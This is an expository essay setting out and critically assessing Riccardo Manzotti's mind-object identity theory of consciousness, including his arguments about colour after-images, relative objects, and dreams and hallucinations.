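# Riccardo Manzotti's Spread Mind Theory: Consciousness as Identical to External Objects

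## The claim that an experience is the object experienced

The spread mind, or mind-object identity, is a theory of consciousness by the Italian philosopher Riccardo Manzotti. Its central claim is that a person's experience of an object is that object, as it exists relative to the person's body. In *Mind-Object Identity* (2019), Manzotti gives the example of a woman, Jacqueline, who sees a red apple. The scene contains two physical things, her body and the apple, and her experience of the apple must be somewhere in it if the experience is physical. A mind-brain identity theorist would say the experience is a process in her brain. Manzotti says it is the apple itself, located where the apple is, and that her working brain is only one of the conditions the experience requires.

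Both parties are physicalists, who hold that everything real, including consciousness, is physical. For Manzotti, being physical means having a place in space and time, having effects, and consisting of matter or energy. Mind-brain identity is the older physicalist account of consciousness. U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), and after him J. J. C. Smart and David Armstrong, proposed that a sensation is a brain process in the way that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Many philosophers doubt that any such account can explain why and how physical processes come with conscious experience, which they call the hard problem. Someone could know all about the firing of Jacqueline's neurons and still, it seems, not know why seeing red is like anything for her. Manzotti thinks the identity theorists were right to identify experience with something physical but picked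 the wrong physical thing.

### From a process to an object

Manzotti has a doctorate in robotics and worked on artificial vision before turning to consciousness, according to his 2017 biography in The New York Review of Books, and he teaches at IULM University in Milan. Around 2011 and 2012, before he identified experience with its object, he held that consciousness is a process joining brain and world. As a piece in The New York Review of Books puts it, the room one sees "becomes, in combination with your faculties, a whole", and this whole is consciousness. On this view, the whole takes at least 100 milliseconds to form in the case of vision, and even in dreams it stays spread between brain and world.

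By 2016, Manzotti no longer counted the brain as part of the experience. In *Experiences are Objects*, Manzotti (2016) identified the experience with the external object alone and gave the body a purely causal role. Two books followed in the autumn of 2017, *Consciousness and Object* and *The Spread Mind*. The 2019 paper revised the notion of a physical object to suit the theory, and Manzotti (2021), in *The boundaries and location of consciousness as identity theories deem fit*, compared the theory with its rivals.

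The change is larger than the word "spread" suggests, because Jacqueline's brain, which is part of her experience on the process view, is not part of it on the identity view. A note in the 2021 paper groups Manzotti's own 2006 article on perception as a process with the sensorimotor theories, which base experience on patterns of movement and sensation. He objects that these patterns, like neurons, lack the properties we find in experience.

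### The argument from matching properties

Manzotti splits mind-brain identity into two claims. PHYSICAL is the claim that consciousness is identical with something physical. BRAINBOUND adds that this physical thing is inside the body or the brain. Philosophers often conflate the two. Jaegwon Kim, for example, wrote that any physicalist will take the felt qualities of experience to depend on the subject's internal states. Manzotti calls this a non sequitur, and he is right, because an apple is as physical as a neuron. One can therefore keep PHYSICAL and replace BRAINBOUND with OBJECTBOUND, the claim that the physical thing is the external object.

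That makes BRAINBOUND optional. Manzotti also wants it to be false, which takes more. He cites an admission by the philosopher Ned Block, who had never heard anyone maintain that a fusiform face area (a patch of cortex involved in seeing faces) would have face experiences if kept alive in a bottle. But this is a point about a piece of a brain, and it leaves open what a whole one can do. The real work falls to an argument about properties:

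1. Consciousness is real, so it is physical.
2. Whatever is identical with an experience must have the properties found in that experience.
3. Jacqueline's experience is red, round and shiny, and nothing in her brain is.
4. The apple is red, round and shiny.
5. So her experience is the apple.

Manzotti presents Step 1 as an assumption. In a companion paper in Italian, *Una teoria dell'identità mente-oggetto* (2016), he remarks that defending physicalism would use up all his space. Dualists will reject the step, and so will illusionists, who deny that consciousness as philosophers usually conceive it is real. Manzotti can still rely on it when arguing against Place or Smart, since they accept it too.

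The rest of the argument relies on Leibniz's law, which has two halves. Let E be the experience, B the brain process and O the apple. The first half is that if E = B, then E and B have all their properties in common. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Manzotti uses it in steps 2 and 3 to conclude that E ≠ B, because E is red and B is not. The second half is that if E and O have all their properties in common, then E = O. Step 5 needs this half. Philosophers do dispute it, and in 2021 Manzotti adopts it "without defending it". He also appeals to Ockham's razor, the rule against multiplying entities without need, to argue that if the apple already has everything we find in the experience, we have no reason to count the experience as a second thing.

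Counting items, Occam's razor favors Manzotti over the dualist but not over Place. The dualist counts three items (body, apple and experience) and Manzotti counts two. Place also counts two, because he identifies the experience with something in the brain that everyone already counts. Manzotti objects that the brain theorist must then bring in special mental properties to account for the red. Whether that is so depends on step 3 and on the sense in which an experience is red.

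Step 4 also faces an objection, since a tradition going back to Galileo denies that apples have colours apart from perceivers. Manzotti answers that the apple is red relative to Jacqueline's body. He adds that if the physical world is colourless, moving colours into the brain does not help, because brains are part of the physical world.

### Place's phenomenological fallacy

Place had offered an answer to that difficulty sixty years earlier. He was responding to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who observed that the sun as we see it, a bright disc in the sky, contains no hint of the brain, and concluded that seeing belongs to a second, psychical series of events. Place attributed this conclusion to what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that when people describe how things look, sound or feel to them, they are describing the literal properties of objects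 on a sort of internal cinema screen.

Place's example is a green after-image, the patch of colour that can linger after someone has stared at something. Place says that nothing green is in front of the person or in their brain. If the report of the after-image described a green object inside the person, physics could not accommodate that object. He argues that we first learn to recognise the real properties of things around us, and only later learn to describe our experiences, which we do by reference to the things that normally cause them, not by inspecting inner objects. To call the after-image green is to say that one is having the sort of experience one normally has when looking at a green patch of light, and this can be true even if no green thing exists anywhere.

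If we apply this to Jacqueline, step 2 fails. Her experience is "red" in the sense that it is the kind she normally has in front of red things, and a grey, wet brain process can fit that description.

Manzotti does not commit the fallacy as Place defined it, because his theory has no inner screen. He even agrees with Place that people who describe their experience are describing the world. But he still takes "red" as a literal property of the experience, which is the step Place showed how to avoid. He does not answer the fallacy by name in any of his main papers from 2016, 2019 and 2021. In the Italian paper he agrees with Place that the brain hypothesis is reasonable and that nobody should dismiss it on logical grounds alone. He then objects that the evidence never came, and that nobody has explained why a succession of changes in membrane potential should be the experience of an apple's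 red. This is a fair complaint about what the brain theory leaves unexplained, but it does not show that an experience of red has to be a red thing.

The nearest he comes to a direct reply is in *Color Afterimages as Filtered Perception of External Physical Colors* (2019), where he rejects the idea that the colour of an after-image is missing from the scene. Staring at a colour makes the visual system partly blind to it, so that one then sees the next surface with that colour taken out:

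after-image = surface − k × stimulus

Each colour is a triple of red, green and blue, and k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the adaptation. If a viewer stares at magenta (1, 0, 1) and then turns to a white wall (1, 1, 1), with k close to 1, the remaining colour is close to green (0, 1, 0). On this account, Place's green was in the light from the wall. The common textbook model predicts a red after-image from a green stimulus, whereas Manzotti's predicts magenta. He had subjects stare at green for 30 seconds and then at grey, and when he asked whether a red or a magenta patch was closer to what they had seen, 99% chose magenta.

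That is good evidence about adaptation but much weaker evidence about where experiences are. Manzotti acknowledges that the idea goes back to Helmholtz. A follower of Place can accept every number in it and still hold that adaptation changes how the brain responds to the light, and that the experience is this response. Manzotti also concedes that the formula makes no prediction when the result is negative. This happens with an after-image in complete darkness, where there is no lit surface to subtract from. His alternative formula, which divides by the stimulus instead of subtracting it, gives no colour in that case.

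### Whether a match is enough

Even if Place is wrong and Jacqueline's experience is literally red, round and shiny, it does not follow that her experience is the apple in front of her. Another apple in the kitchen may have the same properties, and nobody thinks her experience is that apple. The apple she sees differs from the other one in that it is acting on her eyes. Manzotti's working criterion includes this causal connection as well as the matching properties, since he identifies the experience with the external object that causes her neural activity.

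Leibniz's law also requires E and O to share all their properties, not just three. The apple has a mass, a hidden side and perhaps a worm inside, none of which figures in Jacqueline's experience. Manzotti assigns these to an "ideal" apple, which is an abstraction, and keeps for the "actual" apple only what acts on her body. Location is harder to deal with, because things that match in every other respect are still two if they are in different places. One therefore has to know where E is before declaring it indiscernible from O. Yet Manzotti insists that we perceive where our bodies are but not where our experiences are. If so, nobody can observe that Jacqueline's experience is in the same place as the apple, and the argument was meant to establish that it is.

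Place thought resemblance was the wrong test of identity. Lightning is a motion of electric charges, yet we never see charges however closely we look at it. Steady correlation is not enough either, since the tides correlate with the moon's movements but are not the moon. He proposed that we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account directly explains what the ordinary observer reports. One of Manzotti's own models of a good identity theory, the identification of temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy, fits this proposal fairly well. Scientists accept that identity because the motion of molecules explains boiling, freezing and the expansion of gases, even though no single molecule feels warm. By that test, whatever we identify with Jacqueline's experience should explain what she says and does about the apple. The apple and the events in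 her visual cortex each explain much of this, but neither explains it alone.

### The fallacy of the center

In the 2021 paper, Manzotti explains why he thinks so few people have considered that the experience of an apple might be the apple itself. He blames what he calls the fallacy of the center, the assumption that the physical processes of the mind must emanate from the middle of the body, usually the brain. He finds it on both sides of the debate over the mind's boundaries. Andy Clark and David Chalmers began their 1998 paper on the extended mind by asking where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, but took for granted where the mind starts. Jakob Hohwy, who thinks the mind is secluded in the brain, writes that independent evidence about the world would require us "to crawl outside of our own brains". Manzotti grants that brain damage harms the mind, but argues that this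 shows only that the brain is necessary for the mind, not that the mind is located there, just as an artificial lake needs a dam but is not inside it.

The point about necessity is sound, but "fallacy" is a strong word for the rest of it. Changes in the brain go with changes in experience even when the scene stays the same, which gives neuroscientists a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look in the brain. Marvan and Polák defend mind-brain identity against Manzotti in *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing* (2022). Where the charge of fallacy holds, it removes a presumption in favour of the brain but does not create one in favour of the apple. Yet a table in Manzotti's paper, which compares the drawbacks of seven identity theories, lists "None" for mind-object identity. That is hard to square with his adopting a key principle without defence.

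### Other ways of taking the mind outside the head

Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis holds that a cognitive process such as remembering may run partly through things outside the skull. Neither extends the thesis to consciousness. Chalmers argues that consciousness requires information to be directly available for the control of behaviour, and that a process that passes through the environment is too indirect for this. Manzotti's theory does nearly the reverse, leaving the mechanisms of cognition in the body and placing consciousness outside it.

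Enactivists hold that experience is something an organism does when it actively engages with its surroundings. Myin and Zahnoun (2018), in *Reincarnating the identity theory*, turn this into an identity theory on which an experience is an interaction between organism and environment. Manzotti welcomes their point that identity theories have no special tie to the brain, but objects that activities, like neurons, do not have the properties of the world we experience. He also doubts that there are enough different activities to match all the hues people can see.

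Naive realism is the view closest to Manzotti's. It holds that to see an apple is to be directly aware of it, so the apple is part of the experience. But the experience is still a relation between Jacqueline and the apple. Manzotti rejects both the relation and the subject who stands in it. In the 2019 paper, Manzotti writes that brains do not feel and eyes do not see; there is only the apple, existing relative to a body. A reviewer in Australian Book Review called the identity "a leap too far for most philosophers".

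Naive realists, though, can use the relation between perceiver and object to explain why Jacqueline's awareness of the apple ends when she shuts her eyes but the apple remains. A relation can end while the things it joined continue to exist. If the experience is identical to the apple, one cannot end without the other, so when her eyes are shut, either the experience continues or the apple does not exist. Manzotti gives two replies in *Experiences are Objects*, where the example is a banana. The first is that the object continues to exist but belongs only temporarily to the bundle of objects that is someone's mind, as a water molecule belongs temporarily to someone's body. Something must then make the object part of the mind, and the obvious candidate is a causal relation to the body, which brings back much of the naive realist's view. In the second reply, he accepts that the object one sees,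 with just the properties one sees in it, does not exist when no suitable body is there to single it out.

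## Relative objects and the role of the body

People can experience the same object differently. An apple looks bigger to a child than to an adult, and the same room can feel warm to someone who has just been for a run and cold to someone with a fever. But if Jacqueline's experience of the apple is the apple, one would expect everyone who looks at it to have the same experience. The usual explanation for the differences is that each person has a private appearance of the same object. Manzotti cannot use this explanation because his theory does not allow for private appearances. He instead changes what counts as a physical object, using velocity as his model.

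### Velocity and the relative object

Suppose a car travels along a motorway at 100 km/h, behind a lorry that travels at 80 km/h in the same direction. Both figures are relative to the road. Relative to the lorry, the car's velocity is

100 − 80 = 20 km/h

Both velocities are real, the 100 km/h relative to the road and the 20 km/h relative to the lorry. The 20 km/h is not in anyone's mind, since a radar device on a driverless lorry would register it, and if the car ran into the lorry, the damage would depend on the 20 and not on the 100. People leave out "relative to the road" because they all use the road as their reference frame. Manzotti thinks we make the same omission with other properties. When we call a canvas white, we mean that it is white in sunlight relative to a person with normal colour vision.

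For Manzotti, a relative object is a bundle of properties, each of which exists only in relation to another physical object. For the things we experience, that other object is the body, especially the sense organs and the brain. Manzotti insists that being relative to an object is different from being relative to a subject, which would mean depending on a mind. A car's speed of 20 km/h relative to a lorry depends only on the lorry, and a human body is a physical object too. So a room can be warm relative to a runner's body and cold relative to a feverish person's, and neither person is mistaken. A tree that falls in an empty forest sends out pressure waves but makes no sound, for the same reason that a particle alone in space has no velocity.

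This settles the disagreement between the two people but makes it hard to say what they have in common. If both their experiences were identical with the same room, the experiences would be identical with each other, and the two people would have the same experience. So each experience must be identical with a different relative room. Manzotti accepts that an object exists in many versions, one for each thing it is relative to. But he also says that the same room is at once hot and cold, so something must make these two versions of one room. The closest he comes to explaining this is to say, in his account of the "actual" object, that we find it useful to lump such things together.

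### The ideal banana and the actual banana

For Manzotti, an object is actual if its properties belong to a physical process that really takes place, somewhere and at some time. He bases this on the Eleatic principle that to exist is to have effects, which he adopts in 2021 as a working premise without trying to justify it. His version is stronger than the original, in which the visitor from Elea in Plato's *Sophist* requires only that a thing have the power to affect something or be affected. Sydney Shoemaker, whom Manzotti quotes in support, identifies a property by its "potential for contributing" to what things can do. By that standard, a match in a drawer is flammable. Manzotti holds that a property exists only when it has the opportunity to produce its effect, so the match would not be flammable until somebody struck it.

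Manzotti needs the stronger version to answer the objection that a banana has a mass and an inside, which the experience of seeing it lacks. He replies that the banana with all its properties is an ideal object, like a centre of mass or a meridian. It is a list that people compile because it is useful, and it is never complete, since some unusual interaction could always add to it. The actual banana is whatever is acting on the body at the time. It is yellow and curved, but it does not include the infrared radiation that a banana gives off, because nothing in the eye responds to infrared. Likewise, the object that visitors see at the Louvre does not include the Mona Lisa's weight. To explain why the actual banana always seems to be there, he compares it to the light in a fridge, which is on whenever anyone opens the door to check, and he compares the body to the open door.

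This answers the objection, but Manzotti has to give up much of the ordinary banana. He accepts that the banana one sees, the banana one feels and the banana one tastes are different objects, which we lump together for "economical but parochial reasons", since one can eat a banana only once. Yet he introduces the theory by saying that the experience is "the very yellow banana one can grab and eat". If the visual banana is a different object from the tactile one, nobody can grab it. His view also makes it hard to explain why these bananas occur together so reliably. A single banana with a mass and an inside would explain why the yellow thing on the table is heavy and has white flesh under the peel. If that single banana is only a useful list of different objects, the list's usefulness still needs explaining.

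### The dam and the lake

Manzotti also explains the body's role by comparing it to a dam that creates a lake. The river stands for the flow of physical events, the dam for the body, including the brain, and the lake for the object, which in his theory is identical to the experience. Destroying the dam would drain the lake, but in a drought the dam alone would not produce one. Likewise, the body is only one of the conditions for the object's existence. Manzotti applies this to hemineglect, in which people with damage to one side of the brain behave as if half of their surroundings had vanished. On his account, the damage has removed the conditions under which that half exists relative to their bodies.

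The dam comparison is less helpful for explaining how a body could bring an apple, or a version of an apple, into existence. A dam holds back water and changes where it goes, but Jacqueline's eyes do nothing to the apple. Light travels from the apple to her, and apart from any shadow she casts, her looking has effects only within her.

### Colours relative to an eye

Manzotti works out the theory in most detail for colour. If someone stares at a saturated red patch for 30 seconds and then looks at a grey one, the grey patch looks blue-green. Manzotti says the patch is blue-green relative to the adapted eye and grey relative to a rested one, whereas most people would call the blue-green an illusion. In his view, the rested eye has no better access to the true colour. People use it as the standard because it is more common, as they use the ground as the standard for speed.

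Manzotti supports this with tests on coloured surfaces. By his subtraction formula, someone who has adapted to red (1, 0, 0) and then looks at yellow (1, 1, 0) should see green (0, 1, 0), and he reports that 91% of his subjects saw a greenish colour. On a magenta surface, after the same red, 97% saw a bluish one. So the colour of an after-image depends on the surface as well as on the eye, as one would expect if colour were relative in his sense. But a follower of Place can easily accept both results.

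In Manzotti's example, a patch of a computer screen is white at 50 cm and a grid of red, green and blue lights at 1 cm. He says that it is white relative to an eye at the first distance and a grid relative to an eye at the second, and that neither has priority. But the grid does have priority in one respect, because one can work out from it and the limits of human eyesight that the patch will look white at 50 cm, whereas nobody could work out the grid from the white patch alone.

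Colour constancy presents the opposite problem, because the world changes but the experience does not. A banana still looks yellow as the daylight changes. Manzotti compares the visual system to a camera on a rig that moves and tilts with its target, keeping the target's position relative to the camera the same. In the same way, the visual system adjusts to the light, so the banana's relative colour stays the same. He is probably right to treat constancy and after-images together. According to the University of Southampton's *Demystifying a visual illusion* (2025), after-images result from the mechanism that keeps colours stable through the day.

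Manzotti adds that a distant star and a weak lamp nearby could have the same relative property, and that the experience would then be the same. But the star and the lamp are in different places, and if one experience were identical with both, the star would be the lamp. The two can at most share a type of property, and identifying an experience with a type of property is a weaker claim than identifying it with the object one sees.

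After-images seen with the eyes closed are harder for Manzotti to explain, because the wall that was supposed to have the colour is out of sight. He replies that eyelids let some light through, and that in complete darkness no after-image of this kind follows. Mizrahi (2021), in *Naïve Realism and the Colors of Afterimages*, defends a similar account of the colours but concedes that closed-eye cases suggest that adaptation in the cones, the eye's colour receptors, cannot be the whole explanation. Positive after-images, which have the same colour as the original stimulus, often occur even in darkness, when people close their eyes and cover them with their hands. According to Illusions Index's *Negative Afterimages*, this happens because some cones briefly continue to send signals. Manzotti sets these cases aside as persistence of perception. He could treat them as he treats dreams, and say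 that the person is still seeing the original lamp, slightly late. But the coloured patch moves with the eyes, even though the lamp stayed where it was.

Recent findings differ on where after-images originate. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, considered the cones, the colour-opponent neurons further along the visual pathway, and the cortex, and traced the effect to the cones. Brain scans described in *Conscious Perception and State*, a project page of the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggest instead that after-images come from an interaction between the retina and the brain. Manzotti says that the adaptation may take place anywhere, so he can accept either result, but neither supports his view.

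### The distant ruby

Manzotti imagines a ruby on a planet many light years away, where no creature can see red. He says the ruby has no colour, not even an unseen one. Then a person with normal colour vision is born on Earth and points a telescope at the planet. The ruby is now red, and Manzotti places the redness on the planet at the time the light left, which may be before the observer was born.

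Suppose light left the ruby in the year 1000 and reaches an observer in 2000. On Manzotti's account, whether the ruby was red in 1000 depends on whether somebody looks in 2000. He denies that anything goes back in time and says that the object remains undefined until the process that starts from it is complete. This can be read as saying that later events allow us to describe an earlier one in a new way. For example, the Defenestration of Prague in 1618 was the start of a thirty-year war. That description is true only because of what happened up to 1648, but nothing in 1648 acted on Prague in 1618. If the ruby's redness is similar, there is no backward causation.

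Such descriptions have no effects. The officials in Prague would have fallen from the window in the same way if the war had lasted a week. Manzotti needs redness to have effects, because otherwise the Eleatic principle rules it out, and in the 2021 paper he says that the redness of the reddest apple causes him to grab it. If the ruby's redness helped to cause the observer's response, it was there before the observer, and the ruby was never colourless. If the response produced the redness in the year 1000, that is backward causation. He can avoid both conclusions by treating the redness as a later description, but then it has no effects and, by his own principle, does not exist.

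### Is colour like velocity?

The comparison with velocity does not solve this problem for Manzotti, because relative velocity requires no interaction. The car on the motorway has a velocity relative to the Eiffel Tower even if no signal ever passes between them. Velocity is therefore a good model for his claim that properties are relative, but not for his claim that they are actual. Velocity also does not depend on what the reference frame is made of, whereas colour does depend on the body it is relative to. The car does 20 km/h relative to both the lorry and a sack of potatoes in the back, but nothing is red relative to the sack. A thing's colour relative to a body depends on the pigments in the cones and on how the nervous system processes the cones' signals.

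Dispositions are relative to other things, as sugar is soluble in water but not in oil. On a view that goes back to John Locke, to be red is to have the disposition to look red to normal observers in normal light. The ruby has that disposition even when nobody is there, just as sugar in a tin is soluble. Manzotti cannot accept this, since the disposition exists before anything triggers it, and "looking red" brings back the private appearance. But the ruby can be red all along without any appeal to appearances if, as Mizrahi holds, a surface has many colours all the time, each of them a way of reflecting a certain kind of light. The lighting and the visual system select which one a person sees. Snow is white in daylight, yellow through ski goggles and pink at dusk. Tired cones also change which colour is selected, as goggles do, and this accounts for the after-images.

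Manzotti comes close to this view himself. In his paper on after-images, he writes that adaptation reveals colours that are in the external world but that other components normally mask. A masked colour is there before anyone sees it, which is what he denies of the ruby.

Physics also supports his view of objects less than he suggests. He calls the view a direct consequence of standard physics, but in Galileo's and Newton's mechanics only some quantities depend on the reference frame, so velocity does but mass does not. In Einstein's relativity, length and duration also depend on the frame, but electric charge and rest mass do not. A philosopher may still propose that all properties are relative, and Manzotti admits that he has not made the case for each of them.

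### Similar smells and similar neural activity

If experiences are objects, similar experiences should correspond to similar objects. In *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing*, Marvan and Polák follow the philosopher Adam Pautz in arguing that they often do not. Blue surfaces reflect light much as green ones do and quite differently from purple ones, yet blue looks more like purple than like green. Musks smell alike although their molecules differ widely.

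Neural activity fits the experiences better. Howard and colleagues found that patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, which processes smell, matched people's ratings of odour quality. Guerrieri and colleagues tested honeybees with 16 odours and found that distances between the responses in the bees' smell centre predicted how similarly the bees treated the odours. In a study of pain, Coghill and colleagues gave people matched stimuli and found that the only relevant difference between highly sensitive people and the others was in the cortex. Marvan and Polák add that it is unclear which external object a pain could be.

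The bee study is weaker evidence than the others because bees cannot report their experiences, so the researchers could compare neural activity only with behaviour. They also found that the odours' chemical family and carbon-chain length matched the bees' responses fairly well overall. Marvan and Polák grant that a close correspondence does not prove that experiences are brain states, and that they cannot yet explain how a brain state could have the properties of an experience. They argue only that someone who already accepts an identity theory should locate the experience where the match is closer. Manzotti can hardly object to this method, since he chose the apple over the brain by matching properties, and the similarity between smells is also a property we find in experience.

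His better reply is that his critics misdescribe his objects by assuming that he must sort experiences by features that things have independently of any neural response. A car travelling at 100 km/h has the same velocity relative to a lorry travelling at 80 as a car at 120 has relative to a lorry at 100. Likewise, two musks can consist of different molecules and be the same smell relative to a human body. The same painful stimulus can be mild relative to one body and severe relative to another.

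This makes the theory compatible with the evidence, but it leaves Manzotti without an independent way to find out what the relative properties are. One can calculate the car's relative speed of 20 km/h from two other measurements before the car gets near the lorry, but nobody can calculate from the molecules alone how musk smells relative to Jacqueline. To find out how alike two smells are relative to her, one has to ask her, watch what she does or examine her brain. Manzotti could reply with the dam example, in which the depth of a lake may follow the height of the dam more closely than the rainfall, even though the lake is not in the dam. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that correlation alone shows that experience is in the head, but one can measure a lake's depth with a line without looking at the dam. Until someone can do the equivalent for a relative smell, a defender of mind-brain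 identity can accept all the same findings and say that the similarities belong to the brain's response.

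## Dreams, hallucinations and delayed perception

Macbeth sees a dagger where there is no dagger, and Jacqueline may dream of an apple when there is none in the house. If an experience is the object experienced, it is hard to say what these experiences could be. Philosophers know the problem as the argument from hallucination. Against Manzotti it goes as follows:

1. A person, S, experiences an object, O.
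2. O does not exist.
3. So S's experience is not O.

The usual realist reply is disjunctivism, the view that a hallucination is a fundamentally different state from a perception, even when the person cannot tell them apart. Manzotti instead accepts step 1 and denies step 2. On his view, the apple in Jacqueline's dream exists, but it is one she encountered yesterday, or a mixture of several she has encountered over the years. He thinks hallucination is a kind of perception, whereas many neuroscientists describe perception as a kind of hallucination constrained by the senses. In a section heading in *All experience is identity*, Manzotti (2017) describes this reversal as the common-kind assumption "turned upside down".

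Manzotti's reply depends on two claims. The first is that people dream and hallucinate only things they have already encountered, though often in new combinations. The second is that a past object can still be present to someone in the sense that matters for perception.

### How late can perception be?

Light takes about a second to reach us from the moon, eight minutes from the sun, and years from other stars. Even the apple on the desk is slightly in the past by the time Jacqueline's brain responds to it. Manzotti argues that perception has no maximum delay, so a person's present is whatever is now acting on her body, however long ago it happened. On this view, if yesterday's apple is still acting on Jacqueline's brain tonight, it is as present to her as a star she sees in the sky.

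Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, joined Manzotti in defending a similar idea. In *Hallucination and Its Objects*, Byrne and Manzotti (2022) imagine signals from the retina that have to pass through miles of tightly wound nerve, so that one sees a pencil years after its light reached the eye. They then imagine that one sees the pencil in the usual way while a copy of the processed signal stays in a buffer and later makes one see the pencil again. They suggest that hallucination is close to this second case.

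Seeing and remembering can differ without a threshold between them, just as cold days differ from warm ones though no exact temperature separates them. The important difference between seeing a star and remembering an apple may be what happens during the delay. Starlight crosses space largely unaltered, while a memory depends on a trace in the brain that can fade or change long after somebody has eaten the apple. Byrne and Manzotti accept that ordinary remembering is "highly degraded and transformed" compared with seeing, so the perfect copy in the buffer is a poor model for it.

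Identity makes the delay harder to accept. Suppose Jacqueline sees an apple on Sunday, has a pleasant dream about it on Monday and a frightening one on Tuesday. If each experience is the apple, then

E(Sunday) = O, E(Monday) = O and E(Tuesday) = O,

so all three are one experience. Manzotti can answer that they are three relative objects, because her body was in a different state each time. But the apple was gone by Monday, and only her brain changed between the two dreams. He has to say that this change made a difference to which apple existed on Sunday.

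Manzotti does have a good answer to a simpler worry, that when someone glances from one star to its neighbour, her experience seems to leap across many light years in an instant. He replies that nothing travels between the stars, because her experience is first one star and then the other. He compares this to a spotlight sweeping across a very distant wall. The bright patch can cross the wall faster than light, although no light travels along the wall.

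### The pink flying elephant

Most dreams are not replays, so Manzotti also has to find an object for a dream of something that never existed, such as a pink flying elephant. Suppose a man sees a pink building, an elephant at the zoo and a bird in flight on different days. A year later, while sleep shuts out his surroundings, the effects of these three encounters meet in his brain and produce a joint effect. On Manzotti's account, things that produce a joint effect are a single cause, so the building's pink, the elephant and the bird's flight form one physical object whose parts lie in different places and times, and the man's dream is identical to that object.

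Manzotti says a face works the same way. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth are separate things, but they act together on someone's brain and so exist for that person as one face. A tune likewise consists of notes that occur at different times.

The comparison with the face leaves out how the parts are arranged. The eyes are above the nose whether or not anyone's brain puts them together. But the elephant at the zoo was grey, and the pink belonged to a building. The scattered object therefore includes something pink and something elephant-shaped but nothing that is both, whereas the dream elephant is both. Manzotti denied that Jacqueline's experience could be her brain because nothing in the brain is red and round, and by the same test the scattered object is not the dream. He could reply that the object is a pink elephant relative to the dreamer's brain, but then the brain supplies everything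 that distinguishes this dream from a dream of a grey elephant outside a pink building.

### Amalgams of pigs

Byrne and Manzotti begin with ordinary seeing. Someone who looks at a yellow pad on her desk sees that pad, and not an identical one in the stationery cupboard. They express this with the notion of a scene, a proposition that is present to the perceiver and determines how things seem to her. Here the scene concerns that very pad. They then argue:

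1. In hallucination, too, a scene is present and determines how things seem.
2. If so, the scene concerns a particular object, and the hallucinator is aware of it.
3. So hallucinations have objects.

Philosophers who reject step 2 may hold that the scene has a gap where the object should be. Byrne and Manzotti object that a proposition with a gap is neither true nor false, and so does not specify any way for the world to be. Others reject step 1. William Fish holds that hallucinators have no visual experience and only believe that they do, which Byrne and Manzotti think makes them too much like the rare cortically blind patients who insist they can see. M. G. F. Martin holds that hallucinating a lavender bush is just being in a situation that one cannot distinguish, by reflection, from seeing such a bush. Critics reply that a dog cannot reflect, so on this view it would have every such experience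 at once. Martin has answered them at length, and Byrne and Manzotti grant that their survey of the rivals is not conclusive.

Byrne and Manzotti's proposal relies on what they call gerrymandered objects, whose parts are grouped arbitrarily. One example is David Lewis's trout-turkey, which consists of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. The constellation Orion is almost as arbitrary, since its two brightest stars are more than a hundred light years apart. Byrne and Manzotti's claim A is that many such objects exist, and most metaphysicians would agree. We do not normally see a gerrymandered object as one thing, but we can. If a stapler, a sharpener and some pencils started moving together like a flock of birds, we would see the flock as well as its members.

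Claim B is that hallucinators are sometimes aware of scattered objects that appear as one. People hallucinate their mothers, and Byrne and Manzotti see no reason to deny that this is a way of being aware of one's mother. If so, someone could also hallucinate a particular pig together with the wings of a particular parrot. Claim B+ is that hallucinators are always aware either of ordinary objects or of scattered ones that appear as one.

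A hallucinated pig usually resembles no particular pig. Byrne and Manzotti explain this by comparing it to a case in which a person sees one pig with her left eye and a similar pig with her right, and her visual system fuses the two. She sees an object that has two pigs as parts but looks like a single pig. They propose that the typical object of a pig hallucination is an amalgam of this kind, made up of pigs the hallucinator encountered at different times. On this view, whether Macbeth and Macduff are hallucinating the same dagger depends on their past encounters with daggers, even if nobody could ever find out whether they are.

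Claim B is more disputable than it looks. A painter can paint his dead mother from memory without being perceptually aware of her as he works. Similarly, a hallucination that draws on past encounters could be either awareness of the things encountered or a new product that the brain makes from traces of those encounters. Keith Allen, for example, likens hallucination to imagination, in which we are conscious of things as absent. Byrne and Manzotti answer that hallucinations feel like perception. Both sides accept this, but the feeling does not establish what, if anything, the hallucinator perceives.

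If B+ is true, the hallucinator is aware of a physical object, but it doesn't follow that the experience is that object, as mind-object identity requires. A mind-brain identity theorist could accept B+ and add that the awareness is a brain process. The amalgam also fits badly with Manzotti's own theory. Byrne and Manzotti say that the object of a hallucination typically appears a way it is not, since an amalgam of pigs looks like one pig. But if the experience were the amalgam, it would have to have the amalgam's properties.

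In his solo work, Manzotti denies that we ever misperceive. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He says that we see not length but a cluster of geometrical properties that usually goes with it, and that the lines do differ in that cluster. Our mistake is believing that we see length. Similarly, someone looking at a mirage correctly sees a mirror-like reflection but wrongly believes it is water. Applying this reply to the pigs would require a property that the amalgam shares with a single pig and that accounts for everything the hallucinator sees. Byrne and Manzotti do not look for one, because on their account the amalgam only has to look like a pig.

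In *What Can the Naïve Realist Say about Total Hallucinations?*, Logue and Raleigh place the 2022 paper within a wider movement to find objects for hallucinations, and count gerrymandered objects among the "somewhat metaphysically exotic" candidates. They take some encouragement from the paper because Byrne and Manzotti did not set out to defend naive realism, so the search for objects is not just a desperate way to save that theory.

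*What in the world are hallucinations?* is more critical. It lists six apparent differences between hallucination and perception, including that hallucinated things seem private, that they seem to depend on the person's psychology, and that they are often available to only one sense. Finding a scattered object for the hallucinator to perceive does not immediately explain any of these differences. The criticism is partly unfair to Byrne and Manzotti, whose appeal to personal memory gives them an obvious explanation of the privacy and the dependence on psychology. They have more difficulty explaining why a man who has both seen and heard horses would hallucinate a silent one.

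### Blindness, dreams and electrodes

Manzotti has said that a hallucination would refute his theory if it contained an elementary ingredient the person had never encountered. Hallucinations are often surprisingly ordinary. The philosopher H. H. Price took mescaline and saw a pile of very large dead leaves. In the eighteenth century, people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some or all of their sight, saw the coaches and horses of their own time.

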